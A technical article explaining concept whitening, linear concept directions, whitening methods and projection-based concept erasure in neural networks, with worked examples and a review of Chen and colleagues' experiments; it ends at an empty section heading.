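# Concept whitening and orthogonal projection: separating and removing concept directions in neural networks

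## Concept directions, correlation and projection

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a prediction through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. A concept such as "airplane" or "gender" often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, meaning that the numbers tend to shift the same way when the concept is present. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced a layer for image classifiers that transforms the numbers so that chosen concepts lie along separate axes. In concept erasure, researchers instead delete a concept's direction, usually with some form of projection. Separating and removing concepts are different aims, but they use the same few tools from linear algebra.

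People separate concepts mostly to interpret a network. Chen and colleagues point out that a unit that responds strongly to airplanes may not hold everything the network has computed about them, and the rest may be spread across many other units. If each concept has its own axis, an observer can find the images that score highest on the "airplane" axis at a given layer and see what they have in common.

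Removal has other uses, and *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives fairness and interpretability as the main ones. A developer may want to stop a classifier from using gender or race. A researcher may want to know whether a network uses a concept, and can delete the concept and see whether the output changes. This test only works if the deletion leaves unrelated information intact, because damage to that information could also change the output. Removal can also protect privacy, as an organisation that shares its lists of numbers may not want the recipients to work out a person's age or sex from them.

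### Representations and two ways to find a direction

The representation of an input x at a given layer is the vector z = Φ(x), where Φ stands for all the layers up to and including that one. The remaining layers turn z into a prediction. In a language model, z is usually computed for one token (a word or piece of a word) and has several thousand coordinates.

A concept direction is a direction in representation space along which the presence of the concept varies. The claim that such directions exist is empirical, and it holds better for some concepts and layers than for others. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted the LLaMA-2 language models' representations of simple statements ("The city of X is in Y") along the two directions in which they varied most. True and false statements formed visibly separate groups. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis separating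 true from false statements about cities did not always match the axis for the same statements with "not" inserted. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were roughly at right angles further on, and lined up only in later layers. So a direction found with one dataset may represent a narrower concept than its label suggests.

Given examples with and without a concept, the simplest recipe is to average each group and subtract:

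Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average representation of inputs with the concept and μ₀ that of inputs without it. This vector is the mean difference. It needs no training and has no settings to tune. It can also serve as a detector: *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) computes it from 1,600 sentences and classes a new sentence as grammatical when the inner product Δμᵀz is positive. (The inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.)

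The more common method, according to *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), uses the weights of a linear classifier as the concept direction. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to examine a network's intermediate layers. A probe computes a score wᵀz + b and predicts that the concept is present when the score is positive. Training, typically by logistic regression, fits the weights w and the offset b to the labels. The boundary between the two predictions is flat, and w is perpendicular to it.

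A probe can score well even if its direction w does not represent the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 concepts on an image network. For each concept, say "horse", they collected images without a horse that the probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a new probe to pick out those mistakes. No images labelled as horses were used to train the new probe. When tested on images of the real concepts, the new probes were right 74% of the time on average, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The new and ordinary probes also had similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 (the inner product of two vectors scaled to length one, so that 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Much of what a "horse" probe detects is presumably fields, fences and the like. The mean difference has the same problem, because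 anything that regularly accompanies the concept also shifts the averages.

### Why the two recipes disagree

Even with clean data the mean difference and the probe weights can point in quite different directions, and the reason is covariance. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance matrix Σ collects the values for every pair:

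Σ = E[(z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ],

where μ is the mean representation and E takes the average over the dataset. The diagonal of Σ holds each coordinate's variance. Dividing a covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the effect with brain recordings. Suppose one channel records a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, which means weights of (1, −1). The second channel contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large as the first channel's because it is needed to cancel the heartbeat.

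They also give a numerical example in which two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the mean difference, (3, 0), is entirely in the first channel. Within each class, the channels have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the second channel, whose mean is the same in both classes. Including the second channel helps if the goal is prediction, since it raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

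The general rule behind these weights is

w ∝ S⁻¹Δμ,

where S is the covariance matrix within the classes, that is, after subtracting each class's own mean. This is Fisher's linear discriminant. The factor S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class spread widely and more to those in which they sit close together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances within the classes, S⁻¹ only changes the length of Δμ and the recipes agree. Unequal variances are enough to break the agreement. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that multiplying one coordinate by some factor multiplies the mean difference there by the same factor, while an unpenalised logistic probe's weight shrinks by it.

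Multiplying the discriminant weights by either S or the covariance matrix of the whole dataset recovers the direction of the mean difference, though not its length. Probe weights and the mean difference can therefore be converted into each other, up to scale, using a covariance matrix.

Whether the mean difference or the probe weights make the better concept direction depends on its use. Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial concepts into images, such as timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, so that they could compare the same image with and without the concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, and on three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true shift in representation when the concept was added, while the probe weights separated the two groups of images better. Measuring closeness to the true shift slightly favours the mean difference, because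 that shift is also a difference between representations with and without the concept.

Language models show a similar split. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the mean difference with a covariance-adjusted direction in three models, for truthfulness and for sentiment. Detection was measured by AUC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it. On new examples, the adjusted direction reached 0.96 to 0.98 and the mean difference only 0.60 to 0.89. Each direction was then added to the model's representations to change its behaviour, with the side effect on unrelated text held fixed. For truthfulness, the adjusted direction moved the answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it worked about as well.

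The mean difference also seems to be more repeatable than the probe weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits the data into halves and compares the directions from each half, for three models in English, Hausa and Yoruba and for a fourth in English and Hausa. The mean differences agreed better between halves than the probe weights did in all eleven combinations of model and language, in one case scoring 0.724 against 0.182. This evidence is only suggestive, because the uncertainty interval for the gap between the two methods included zero in four of the eleven combinations, and the choice of layers favoured the mean difference.

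### What batch normalisation leaves undone

Many networks already contain a layer that tidies up the representation. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015), with the aim of speeding up training. For each coordinate zᵢ the layer computes

γᵢ (zᵢ − mᵢ) / √(vᵢ + ε) + βᵢ,

where mᵢ and vᵢ are that coordinate's mean and variance over the current batch of training examples, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets the scale γᵢ and the shift βᵢ. Once training is over, fixed estimates of the mean and variance usually take the place of the batch values. Before the final scale and shift, every coordinate has mean zero and variance close to one.

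The layer normalizes each coordinate separately, so two coordinates with a correlation of 0.9 before the layer still have a correlation of 0.9 after it. Ioffe and Szegedy had started from the idea of removing correlations as well, but *Recurrent Batch Normalization* (2016) notes that this requires a computationally demanding matrix inversion. A layer with 512 coordinates has 512 variances and 130,816 distinct covariances.

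Chen and colleagues describe two geometric faults that can spoil concept directions in ordinary layers. One is that the data may lie far from the origin. Some methods represent a concept by a unit vector pointing from the origin to the examples that show it, and when the data are far away, all such vectors point in nearly the same direction. For example, if two concepts are centred at (100, 1) and (100, −1), the cosine between their vectors is 0.9998. The mean difference avoids this problem because subtraction cancels the common offset, but a detector that checks the sign of Δμᵀz is still affected. Chen and colleagues consider the fault easy to fix by centring the data.

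Correlation between coordinates also distorts the inner product, and neither centring nor scaling removes it. Correlated coordinates elongate the cloud, so two unrelated concepts towards the same end of it will have a large inner product. For example, if two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, concepts centred at (2, 1.5) and (1.5, 2) have a cosine of 0.96. They look nearly identical, but most of that similarity comes from the shape of the cloud.

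### Whitening and projection

Whitening is the linear map that removes the elongation. It subtracts the mean and multiplies by a matrix W:

z ↦ W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

After whitening, every coordinate has mean zero and variance one, and no two coordinates are correlated, so the covariance matrix is the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The data then have the same variance in every direction. Rotating them preserves this, so many choices of W are valid. A common choice is the symmetric one, W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix before whitening.

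Whitening also makes the two methods agree, because Fisher's discriminant points along the mean difference when the covariance matrix is the identity. But whitening alone doesn't put unrelated concepts at right angles. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, symmetric whitening reduces the cosine between the two concept centres from 0.96 to 0.44.

Projection is the tool for removal. Let u be a direction of length one. The number uᵀz measures how far z extends along u, and subtracting that much of u from z leaves a vector with no extent along u:

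Pz = z − (uᵀz)u = (I − uuᵀ)z.

For a unit vector u, the matrix P = I − uuᵀ is an orthogonal projection. It sends u to zero and leaves every vector orthogonal to u unchanged. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (2, 1), the component of z along u is 2, and the projected vector is Pz = (0.8, −0.6). Applying P again has no further effect. To remove several directions at once, one subtracts uuᵀ from I for each vector u in a set of mutually orthogonal unit vectors.

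An advantage of orthogonal projection is that it maps z to the closest point with no component along u. However, values along perpendicular axes can still be correlated in the data, so deleting one coordinate can leave another that partly predicts it.

An oblique projection deletes a direction and also adjusts other coordinates. For a single direction a, its matrix is I − abᵀ, where b is any vector with bᵀa = 1. Like an orthogonal projection, it sends a to zero, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once. But the amount it subtracts from a vector z depends on bᵀz, not on the extent of z along a. When b is parallel to a, the projection is orthogonal.

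### A running example with two coordinates

A two-dimensional example makes it possible to work through all of these operations by hand. The representations z = (z₁, z₂) have mean zero, each coordinate has variance 5, and the covariance between them is 4. The covariance matrix Σ over all inputs, with and without the concept, therefore has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The concept label y is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. The average representation is (1, 0) for inputs labelled +1 and (−1, 0) for those labelled −1. As in the brain recordings, the label shifts the average of only the first coordinate, while the second coordinate varies along with the first.

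## How a concept-whitening layer works

A concept-whitening layer replaces a batch normalisation layer in an image classifier. It subtracts the mean μ from a representation z, multiplies by a whitening matrix W and rotates the result with an orthogonal matrix Q, so its output is

QᵀW(z − μ).

The whitening matrix W must satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ and depends only on Σ, the covariance of the representations. Q depends on the concepts. It is an orthogonal matrix, so its columns, which serve as the new axes, have length one and are at right angles to one another. Multiplying by Q or its transpose therefore rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. The activation on axis j is the inner product of the whitened vector with column qⱼ, and Chen and colleagues choose Q so that this activation is high for images of concept j.

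### Why the rotation is free

The covariance matrix of the output is Qᵀ(WΣWᵀ)Q. The condition on W makes WΣWᵀ the identity matrix, so the covariance reduces to QᵀQ, which is the identity for every orthogonal Q. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that, conversely, every whitening matrix is the symmetric one, Σ^(−1/2), followed by some rotation. The data alone therefore give no reason to prefer one rotation over another, so the concepts can be used to choose one.

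In the running example, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and the symmetric whitening matrix is

W = (1/3) × [rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2)].

Squaring W gives Σ⁻¹, as it should. The mean of the inputs labelled +1 moves from (1, 0) to (2/3, −1/3). With only one concept, the best axis points straight at that mean, so q₁ = (2, −1)/√5, and the other axis has to be perpendicular to it, q₂ = (1, 2)/√5. In terms of the original coordinates, the two outputs are

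(5z₁ − 4z₂)/(3√5) and z₂/√5.

The output on the concept axis has variance one and averages 0.75 for the label +1 and −0.75 for −1. Before the layer, the class averages of z₁ were 0.45 standard deviations from zero. The layer increases this separation by subtracting part of z₂, just as subtracting the heartbeat channel cleaned up the brain recording. The other output is a rescaled z₂, and its average is the same for both labels.

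The weights (5, −4) are proportional to those of Fisher's discriminant. This is true for any layer with a single concept, but not for a layer with several, because its axes must also be perpendicular to each other.

### Choosing and computing the whitening matrix

The two best-known whitening matrices both start from the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. In the running example, the variance is 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). PCA whitening, named after principal component analysis, rotates the data until the eigenvectors become the axes and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. ZCA whitening (zero-phase component analysis) does the same and then rotates back. Its matrix is

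W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ = Σ^(−1/2),

where the columns of D are the eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the eigenvalues. The input (2, 1) becomes (1, 0) under ZCA whitening and (0.71, 0.71) under PCA whitening.

The choice matters because the layer recomputes W for every batch of training images, while Q stays the same for many batches. If W changes abruptly, the axes in Q no longer point at their concepts. For a fixed dataset, the choice wouldn't matter, since a rotation follows anyway. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018) found in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* that PCA whitening has this fault. It sorts the eigenvectors by variance, so when two variances are close, their order may flip from one batch to the next, which swaps the two coordinates. A four-layer network trained with PCA whitening on images of handwritten digits did about as well as random guessing. With ZCA whitening, the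 same network trained better than without any whitening.

ZCA whitening avoids the swaps because it rotates the data back to the original axes. Kessy and colleagues prove that it gives the smallest average squared distance between the centred and whitened data of any whitening matrix. In the running example, this distance is 4 for ZCA whitening and at least 6.3 for PCA whitening, whichever signs the eigenvectors take.

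Exact ZCA whitening needs an eigendecomposition for each batch, which graphics processors handle slowly. Chen and colleagues instead adapt IterNorm, an approximation that Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Iterative Normalization*. IterNorm divides Σ by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is the total variance. The scaled matrix, Σ_N, has no eigenvalue above one. Starting from P₀ = I, the method then repeats

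Pₖ = ½(3Pₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁³Σ_N)

for T steps, and uses P_T divided by the square root of the trace as W. These are Newton's iterations for an inverse square root, and they need only matrix multiplications. For a layer with 128 coordinates, five iterations took 13.9 milliseconds per training step, against 35.0 for whitening by eigendecomposition.

The number of steps determines how close the output is to fully whitened. In the running example, the two eigenvectors hold 90% and 10% of the total variance. One step brings their variances to 0.99 and 0.21, and five steps bring both above 0.99. Directions with a smaller share of the variance need more steps. For a direction with an average share in a 512-coordinate layer (1/512), the same formula gives a variance of only 0.11 after five steps and 0.996 after ten.

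This matters more for concept whitening than for ordinary whitening. If the variances along the eigenvectors are unequal, a rotation mixes those directions and some correlation returns. The freedom to choose Q therefore depends on how accurate the preceding whitening is.

### Fitting the rotation to the concepts

For each concept, the developer collects a separate set of images that show it. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the classifier learned to recognise scenes from the Places365 dataset. The concept images came from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, and each was cropped to the relevant object. No image needs both a scene label and a concept label.

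Let mⱼ be the average whitened representation of the images of concept j. The alignment objective is to maximise

q₁ᵀm₁ + q₂ᵀm₂ + … + qₖᵀmₖ, subject to QᵀQ = I,

where k is the number of concepts. Each term is the average activation of a concept's images on that concept's axis. With 512 coordinates and seven concepts, the other 505 axes do not appear in the objective at all. They only have to be perpendicular to the concept axes and to each other.

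The objective uses only images that contain the concept, whereas a linear probe also needs images without it. Whitening partly compensates by giving every axis mean zero and variance one over the main dataset, so no axis can have a high activation for every image. However, the main images are whole scenes and the concept images are cropped objects. Any feature that distinguishes crops from scenes will shift all the concept means in the same direction, and the objective cannot separate that shift from the concepts.

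Training alternates between two tasks. In the first, the network processes a batch of main images, and gradient descent adjusts the ordinary weights to classify them while Q stays fixed. The layer also updates its running averages of μ and W. After every 20 such batches, the network processes a batch of images for each concept and updates Q while everything else stays fixed.

An ordinary gradient step would spoil the right angles between the columns of Q, so Chen and colleagues use a Cayley transform. Let G be the gradient of the negative objective. Its column for concept j is −mⱼ, estimated from the current batch, and its columns for the unassigned axes are zero. The update is

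A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ, Q ← (I + ηA/2)⁻¹(I − ηA/2)Q,

where η is the step size. The matrix A changes sign when transposed, and for any such matrix the factor in front of Q is orthogonal. The new Q is therefore exactly orthogonal however large the step. In the running example, suppose that Q starts as the identity matrix and η is 1. The concept axis then has to turn by 26.6 degrees. The first update turns it by 18.9 degrees and the second by another 5.7.

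The algorithm chooses η for each update by searching along the curve of possible updates, and it uses a running average of G to smooth out differences between batches. The updates can stall at points where A is zero but the objective is not at its maximum, and the method relies on the randomness of the batches to get past them. One update usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 matrix inversions, and Chen and colleagues report that training is not significantly slower than with batch normalisation.

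Because of this alternation, the concept images never change the network's earlier layers. If two concepts have similar representations, the alignment step can only rotate the axes, so any training signal that moves the concepts apart has to come from the main classification task.

### Feature maps and pretrained networks

In a convolutional network, a layer outputs d feature maps for each image, one per channel. Each map holds a number for every position in an h × w grid over the image. The concept-whitening layer treats each position as a separate example with d coordinates, so a batch of n images supplies h × w × n vectors. The layer whitens and rotates all of them with the same matrices, then returns each to its original position. The map for the "airplane" axis then shows where in the image the network finds something like an airplane.

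The alignment objective uses one number per image, so the map has to be reduced to a single value. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of doing this in an 18-layer network, scoring each by the AUC of its activations. At the second layer, where "airplane" means something like a pale object on a blue background, the average over the map reached 0.820 and the maximum 0.716. At the 16th layer the maximum did better, reaching 0.904 for "bed" against 0.853 for the average, presumably because an object fills only part of the image and averaging dilutes its activation.

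As a compromise, the concept-whitening layer takes the maximum within each small block of the feature map and then averages the maxima. This method scored 0.818 for "airplane" at the second layer and 0.906 for "bed" at the 16th. Averaging only the positive values scored higher for "bed" at the 16th layer (0.924) but much lower at the second (0.614, against 0.692 for the compromise).

Developers can add a concept-whitening layer to a trained classifier by replacing one batch normalisation layer and keeping all the other weights. Some further training is necessary because the next layer's weights suit the old axes. If the next operation were linear, adjusting its weights could cancel the rotation exactly. But a network typically applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate straight after normalisation, so the result depends on the axes. Chen and colleagues found that one epoch, meaning one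 pass through the training data, was usually enough, with accuracy within one percentage point of the original on scene recognition.

### The alignment problem has an exact solution

Chen and colleagues say they use gradient steps because the alignment problem is a linear programme with quadratic constraints, a class they call generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. The class does contain hard problems, but the objective as they write it is easy to optimise. The derivation that follows is not in their paper, though it resembles Kessy and colleagues' proof that ZCA whitening changes the data least.

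Put the concept means side by side as the columns of a matrix M with d rows and k columns, and let Qₖ be the matrix of the k concept axes. The objective is then the trace of QₖᵀM. The singular value decomposition writes any such matrix as

M = USVᵀ,

where U has k perpendicular unit columns uᵢ, V is a k × k orthogonal matrix with columns vᵢ, and S is diagonal with entries sᵢ that are zero or positive. Substituting this into the trace and reordering the factors turns the objective into

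s₁(u₁ᵀQₖv₁) + … + sₖ(uₖᵀQₖvₖ).

Each bracket is an inner product of two vectors of length one, since multiplying by Qₖ does not change the length of vᵢ. No bracket can exceed one, so the objective cannot exceed the sum of the sᵢ. The choice

Qₖ = UVᵀ

makes every bracket equal to one and reaches that limit. Any set of perpendicular unit vectors can fill the remaining columns of Q.

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Because the axes all have length one, maximising the trace gives the set of perpendicular axes with the smallest total squared distance to the concept means. For seven concepts and 512 coordinates, finding these axes takes one decomposition of a 512 × 7 matrix, which requires far less computation than a training step.

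Gradient steps are still useful because the layer's actual objective differs slightly from this one. The layer takes the maximum activation within each block, and the position of that maximum depends on qⱼ, so the activation is not linear in qⱼ. There is therefore no fixed mean mⱼ to put into M, and the decomposition solves the problem only for a given selection of positions. Averaging over the map would have kept the objective linear, but at the 16th layer it ranked the concept images less well.

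The other reason for small steps is that training runs in batches. Each update uses only a small sample of every concept, and the concept means drift as the earlier layers learn. Solving exactly for each new sample would make the axes jump, and the later layers would have to keep adapting to new ones. Small steps avoid this. This reason is weaker than pooling, because one could instead apply the decomposition to running averages of the concept means.

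### Two concepts 60 degrees apart

The solution puts the axes at right angles, but whitening does not put the concept means at right angles. We can calculate the effect of this mismatch for two concepts, though this calculation, like the earlier one, does not come from Chen and colleagues.

Suppose that the whitened means of two concepts have length one and are 60 degrees apart. The axes must be 90 degrees apart, so there are 30 degrees to make up. If the first axis lies θ degrees outside its concept, the second lies 30 − θ degrees outside its own, and the objective is

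cos θ + cos(30° − θ).

This is largest at θ = 15°, where each axis is 15° from its own concept's average image. Each average image has an activation of cos 15° = 0.966 on its own concept's axis and cos 75° = 0.259 on the other concept's axis.

The objective is 1.93, close to the 2 that two perfectly aligned axes would give, but an average image of one concept still scores about 27% as high on the wrong axis as on the right one. If the concepts were "airplane" and "sky", a moderate activation on the "sky" axis could come from an airplane with no sky in view. If the concepts were 30 degrees apart, the activations would be 0.866 on the right axis and 0.5 on the wrong one. When concepts are more than 90 degrees apart, each has a negative activation on the other's axis.

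When two whitened means differ in length, the concept with the longer mean gets the more accurate axis. If one mean is twice as long as the other, the best axes lie 9.9 degrees from the longer mean and 20.1 degrees from the shorter. The length of a whitened mean measures how far the concept lies from the average image, relative to the spread of the data in that direction.

### Where whitening becomes unstable

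During training, the layer has to estimate Σ from a batch. A batch with fewer examples than coordinates has no variance in some directions, so implementations add a small constant ε to every variance, as batch normalisation does. Even a batch with twice as many examples as coordinates gives poor estimates. Suppose the true variance is one in every direction, so the data need no whitening. With 1,024 independent examples and 512 coordinates, the estimated variances would range from about 0.09 to 2.9, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices. Whitening would then stretch one direction by a factor of about 3.4, and that direction would change from batch to batch.

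This problem is smaller in convolutional layers because every position in a feature map counts as an example. A batch of 64 images with 7 × 7 maps supplies 3,136 vectors, but neighbouring positions are similar, so these vectors provide less information than 3,136 independent examples would.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening*, measured the resulting noise by normalising the same input with many different random batches and recording how far the output moved from its average. With simulated data and batches of 1,024, the noise grew with the number of coordinates for every whitening method. PCA whitening was the noisiest, and larger batches hardly reduced its noise. ZCA whitening was the least noisy of the three exact methods they tested, but batch normalisation was less noisy still. This noise can cancel out the benefit of whitening.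 In a small network with 256 units per layer, batch normalisation trained better than full ZCA whitening.

A common remedy is to split the coordinates into groups and whiten each group separately, because a small covariance matrix needs fewer examples to estimate. With groups of 16, ZCA whitening trained better than batch normalisation in the same network. In the original experiments by Huang and colleagues in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, a layer of 128 units with batches of 256 face images also trained faster with groups of intermediate size than with all coordinates whitened together or each one only standardised.

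But grouping does not suit concept whitening well. It leaves the correlations between groups in place, and a rotation that mixes coordinates from different groups can spread those correlations to the concept axes. Restricting the rotation to one group at a time would prevent this, but it would also confine each concept to a few of the network's channels.

The noise also affects the finished network, which needs one fixed W for new images. Chen and colleagues average the whitening matrices from the training batches. Huang and colleagues, in their study of batch noise, found it more stable to average the covariance matrices and compute W once at the end. For example, if a direction has a true variance of 1 and the batches estimate it as 0.5 and 1.5 equally often, the average covariance is correct. But the average of 1/√0.5 and 1/√1.5 is 1.12, so the averaged whitening matrix leaves that direction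 with a variance of 1.24 instead of 1.

Larger batches do not solve every problem with exact whitening. In the IterNorm experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits using all 60,000 training images as a single batch, which eliminates the noise from sampling batches. Exact whitening still trained less efficiently than five steps of IterNorm and did worse on test images. They attribute this to exact whitening giving all directions the same variance, which amplifies low-variance directions that may be mostly noise.

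*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, September 2026) measures this effect by whitening the final representations that several image and text networks produced for 5,000 captioned photographs. In each case, the leading directions, between 67 and 205 out of 512 or 768, accounted for 66 to 69% of the average squared length before whitening and 9 to 27% afterwards. For images in one version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the share of the 95 leading directions out of 768 fell from 66 to 12%.

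The second set of figures follows from whitening itself, after which any 95 of 768 directions hold 95/768 of the total variance. Only the unevenness before whitening depends on the data. The figures come from final outputs, and the imbalance may be larger or smaller in the middle layers of an image classifier.

Low-variance directions can also be useful, since a feature may vary little across a dataset because it is rare. Ahnouch and Elaachak also tested whether the length of a whitened representation could distinguish everyday photographs from other kinds of images. For a smaller version of CLIP, the part of the length outside the leading directions had an average AUC of 0.896, while the part within them had an average of 0.414, slightly worse than chance.

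The main risk in concept whitening is a noisy estimate of the concept means. If a concept's images vary about as much as the rest of the data, averaging n of them leaves an error of about 1/√n in each whitened coordinate. Over d coordinates, the total error has a length of about √(d/n), or 2.8 for 512 coordinates and 64 images. Directions that had low variance before whitening contribute as much to this error as high-variance ones. If the true mean is shorter than the error, an axis fitted to a single batch would mostly reflect noise, so it helps to average the gradients over many batches.

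IterNorm limits the damage by stopping early. Five steps bring the variance of the leading directions close to one but barely stretch the smallest directions. On a standard set of small photographs, Huang and colleagues found that seven steps gave clearly higher test error than five. But stopping early leaves the output not fully white, so in concept whitening the rotation can reintroduce correlations. *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization* (2021) describes the balance between noise and degree of whitening as difficult to optimise even in ordinary networks, which have no concept axes to keep apart.

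## What concept whitening did in its first tests

Chen and colleagues tested concept whitening mainly on Places365, where a network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They took four networks already trained on this task, replaced one batch normalisation layer in each with a concept whitening layer, and trained each network for one more epoch. In each of five runs, they aligned the new layer with three concepts drawn at random from the 80 object types in MS COCO. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly (top-1 accuracy) before and after the replacement. The later figure is an average over the runs and the different layers they replaced. The last column gives the change in top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the correct scene is among the network's five highest-ranked predictions.

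| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, concept whitening | Change in top-1 (points) | Change in top-5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

No network lost more than 0.6 points of accuracy. The small gains in the last two rows are weak evidence that whitening improves accuracy, because the whitened networks had an extra epoch of training that the original networks did not.

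Accuracy varied with the depth of the replaced layer, which the averages don't show. In ResNet18, top-1 accuracy was 53.9% or 54.0% when the replaced layer was anywhere from the 2nd to the 12th, but 53.5% at the 16th, one point below the original. In ResNet50, replacing one of the first 14 layers raised accuracy from 54.7% to 55.2% or 55.3%, while replacing a later one left it about the same, at 54.6% to 54.8%. The loss at the 16th layer of ResNet18 matters because most of the interpretability results come from that layer.

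Raising the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than 0.5 points. But nine concepts are few for a layer with 512 axes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, still lists it as a challenge to give every unit in part of a network a concept that people can understand. It presents concept whitening as one approach.

### How far apart the concepts are

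The purpose of whitening is to stop unrelated concepts from looking alike. To check this, Chen and colleagues aligned the 16th layer of ResNet18 with seven concepts and computed the cosine between the representations of every pair of concept images. Let d_pq be the average cosine between an image of concept p and an image of concept q, and d_pp the average between two images of concept p. They measure the similarity of two concepts by

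d_pq / √(d_pp d_qq).

This ratio is exactly the cosine of the angle between the two concepts' average representations, if each representation is scaled to length one before averaging. Across pairs of concepts, the ratio averaged 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening, which correspond to angles of 20 and 70 degrees.

A third network had ordinary batch normalisation and an extra loss that trained it to identify the seven concepts from the first few coordinates of the layer. Its ratio of between-concept to within-concept similarity was 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of 32 degrees. The average cosine between images of different concepts, d_pq, was about 0.74 with or without the extra loss, compared with 0.05 with concept whitening. Dividing these averages by the ratios gives a rough estimate of the similarity within a concept, which is 0.79 in the standard network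 and 0.87 with the extra loss. The loss therefore seems to have made images of the same concept more similar without making images of different concepts less similar.

This is because a classifier can separate concepts without making their directions perpendicular. Suppose two concepts are centred at (7, 2) and (7, −2), and no image lies more than one unit from its centre. The sign of the second coordinate then always identifies the concept, even though the cosine between the centres is 0.85. Shrinking the first coordinate from 7 to 2 would make the centres perpendicular but wouldn't improve accuracy. The extra loss also didn't constrain most of the 512 coordinates, so they could hold whatever the concept images had in common.

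For concept whitening, the same division gives a similarity within a concept of only about 0.14, so the representations of two airplane images are also nearly at right angles to each other. Each representation shares a small component with those of other airplanes, and most of the rest differs from image to image.

Some of the improvement may come from centring alone, because the learned shift at the end of batch normalisation can raise all the cosines. Centring the standard network's output before measuring the cosines would have shown how much of the improvement came from removing correlations.

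An average angle of 70 degrees between concept means also means that perpendicular axes can't all point exactly at them. For example, if seven concept means have length one and a cosine of 0.35 between every pair, the exact solution to the alignment problem gives an average image of each concept an activation of 0.94 on its own axis and 0.14 on each of the other six.

### Concept purity

Chen and colleagues measured concept purity on object crops from MS COCO. Purity is the AUC for distinguishing crops of one object type from crops of the other 79 types by their activation on that concept's axis. At the 16th layer of ResNet18, purity was 0.993 for "airplane" and 0.966 for "person".

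The first tests compared concept whitening with three other methods, using concept-whitening layers trained for 14 concepts, seven at a time, at eight different depths. Two of the other methods, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) and interpretable basis decomposition, use the weights of a linear classifier as the concept direction in an unmodified network. The third used the single filter, or channel, with the highest AUC for the concept. The concept-whitening axes were generally the purest, though not for every concept at every depth.

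The classifiers were at a disadvantage. They were trained to distinguish crops of the concept from random scenes in the main dataset, but were tested on distinguishing crops of one object from crops of other objects. A classifier that relied partly on whether an image was a crop would do badly on this test. Linear probes trained with the other object types as negative examples would have been a stronger baseline.

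An axis can also get a high AUC by responding to something that often appears with the concept. The crops are rectangles, so a crop of an airplane usually includes some sky, while a crop of a pizza does not. An axis that responded to sky would therefore rank most airplanes above most pizzas, much as the "horse" probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues seem to have relied on a horse's surroundings. In the 2020 experiments, one photograph of a sunset ranked higher on the "airplane" axis as the concept-whitening layer moved deeper into the network, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may use sky to detect airplanes.

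The error bars come from splitting the test images into five parts, so they do not include variation between training runs, which can be large. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used the published code in a small network that decided whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2". In most runs, only one of the two axes reached an AUC above 0.8.

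### What early layers respond to

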